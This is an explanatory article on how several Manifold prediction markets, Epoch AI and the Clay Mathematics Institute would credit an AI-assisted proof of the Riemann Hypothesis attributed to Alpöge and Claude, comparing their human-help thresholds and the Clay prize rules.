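Manifold users had tried several definitions before the proof arrived. Two markets, *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2035?* and *Will Artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2050?*, used the same strict one. Under the 2035 market's rules, people may design, train and prompt the model but may not add new mathematical insights, and the "complete logical argument must be produced autonomously by the AI". A trader there asked what would happen if AI played a major role but the prize went to its human user, and was told that a person "cannot provide any part of the solution". Nobody answered a similar question on the 2050 market.

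Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* allows a little human help. A collaboration probably won't count unless the AI did more than 90% of the work, though people may rewrite an essentially complete proof to make it easier to read. The author may also treat a proof as a collaboration if it depends on something a person wrote in the previous three months. A problem that a human had already solved doesn't count, which excludes most solutions an AI finds by searching the literature.

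Epoch AI has a lower threshold for its collection of unsolved problems. Some of these problems require finding an object that may not exist. If a proof shows that the object doesn't exist, Epoch AI says in *About FrontierMath* that it will credit AI if the resolution was "primarily AI-generated" and remove the problem if it was primarily human.

Manifold's *Will an AI solve any important mathematical conjecture before January 1st, 2030?* instead requires one decisive idea. The AI must have "autonomously discovered the primary breakthrough", and its summary must fit into 5,000 words and 2,000 mathematical symbols. Given that summary, a mathematician from a few years earlier should probably have been able to finish the proof within a year, without modern AI. This is a sensible way to separate insight from routine work, but it assumes that a proof has one main insight. Alpöge described tens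 of surprising steps, and no one could write out 17 million lines of Lean in a year, so an AI could do all the work on a proof like this one and still fail the test.

At the other extreme, Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis* required only that an AI write out a correct proof by the end of 2025. If a person had proved the hypothesis and someone had trained a model to repeat the paper word for word, the question's creator would have resolved the question yes.

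### One proof, several answers

The Riemann proof fails the strict Millennium wording even if Claude wrote every line, because Alpöge's combination of ideas was a human insight. It easily passes the "write" wording, because Claude can write out the proof and it doesn't matter who thought of it. The table applies these and other tests only to the division of work, not to deadlines or publication.

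| Test | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Complete argument produced "autonomously", with no human insights | no |
| More than 90% of the work by AI | yes if work means lines of proof, doubtful if it means ideas |
| "Primarily AI-generated" | probably yes |
| AI "autonomously discovered the primary breakthrough" | doubtful |
| AI can write out the proof | yes |

A good argument for the strict test is that it measures whether AI can replace a mathematician, while a looser test might only measure how good a tool AI has become. But the people with the best models and the strongest wish to solve a famous problem are often mathematicians, and they are unlikely to leave the work to AI for the sake of a forecasting question. One trader in the 2035 market asked why AI would solve a problem before AI and humans together did. The trader thought the price should be 5% at most, while the market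 stood at 50% in February 2026.

Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* avoids much of this by offering separate answers. In February, traders gave 1.7% to a proof by people alone, 3% to one by AI working "(mostly) independently", 20% to a collaboration with substantial contributions from both, and 75% to no proof. So they thought a proof involving AI had about an 87% chance of being a collaboration. They were right about that part, and Alpöge's account fits the collaboration answer well.

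That market could still produce an odd result, because it also requires publication in a prestigious journal. Months before Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared with other mathematicians a draft proof of more than 900 pages, written without AI. Masullo says it is far from ready and has a number of problems. If Masullo repairs it and a journal publishes it first, a trader could argue that "Pure Human Effort" was the first approach to meet all the conditions. A referee reading 50 pages a day would need nearly 14 years to read Alpöge's prose version, although mathematicians will probably find a much shorter one.

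None of these Manifold markets is known to have resolved on the November proof. The deadline for the one about writing it out had passed nearly 11 months earlier. The creator of the market on 129 conjectures may have to judge two cases, because the list also includes the Jacobian conjecture. Another market, *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?*, will probably resolve "no" for a simpler reason, which is that the first public proof came from someone at Anthropic using Anthropic's model. Its main condition is which organisation discovers the proof, so the amount of human help hardly matters.

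### Whether Clay can pay for a machine's proof

Several of these markets rely on the Clay Mathematics Institute. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) date from 2018 and don't mention AI. The institute may award a prize only after the solution has appeared in a suitable refereed publication, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. An advisory committee of at least three people then examines the solution. A Lean file that passes every checker doesn't by itself meet any of the formal conditions, though the institute may relax its standards for the publication if experts advise that the solution is probably correct.

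Even if a journal had published the Riemann proof the day after the announcement, the two-year wait would last until late November 2028. The creator of the "write" market had guessed that review would take about a year. The strict Millennium markets accept "an officially accepted CMI submission" as evidence, but the institute doesn't take submissions, so a peer-reviewed paper is the only practical route.

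The rules allow the institute to give a prize to "one person" or divide it among "multiple solvers" or their heirs. Claude presumably can't receive one, but nothing in the rules excludes a mathematician who used AI. The institute may also give part of a prize to someone whose earlier work was crucial to the solution. If it can't decide who deserves credit, it may award nothing.

The Israeli newspaper Globes (2026) reported on December 2 that the institute was struggling to decide whether Alpöge could have the prize. Two days later, in *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but awarded nothing. It acknowledged that it had written the rules when computers and formal verification were much less capable, but said the principles behind the rules were still valid. Those principles include broad acceptance "that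 flows from understanding", so the institute is waiting for people to understand the proof as well as for computers to check it.
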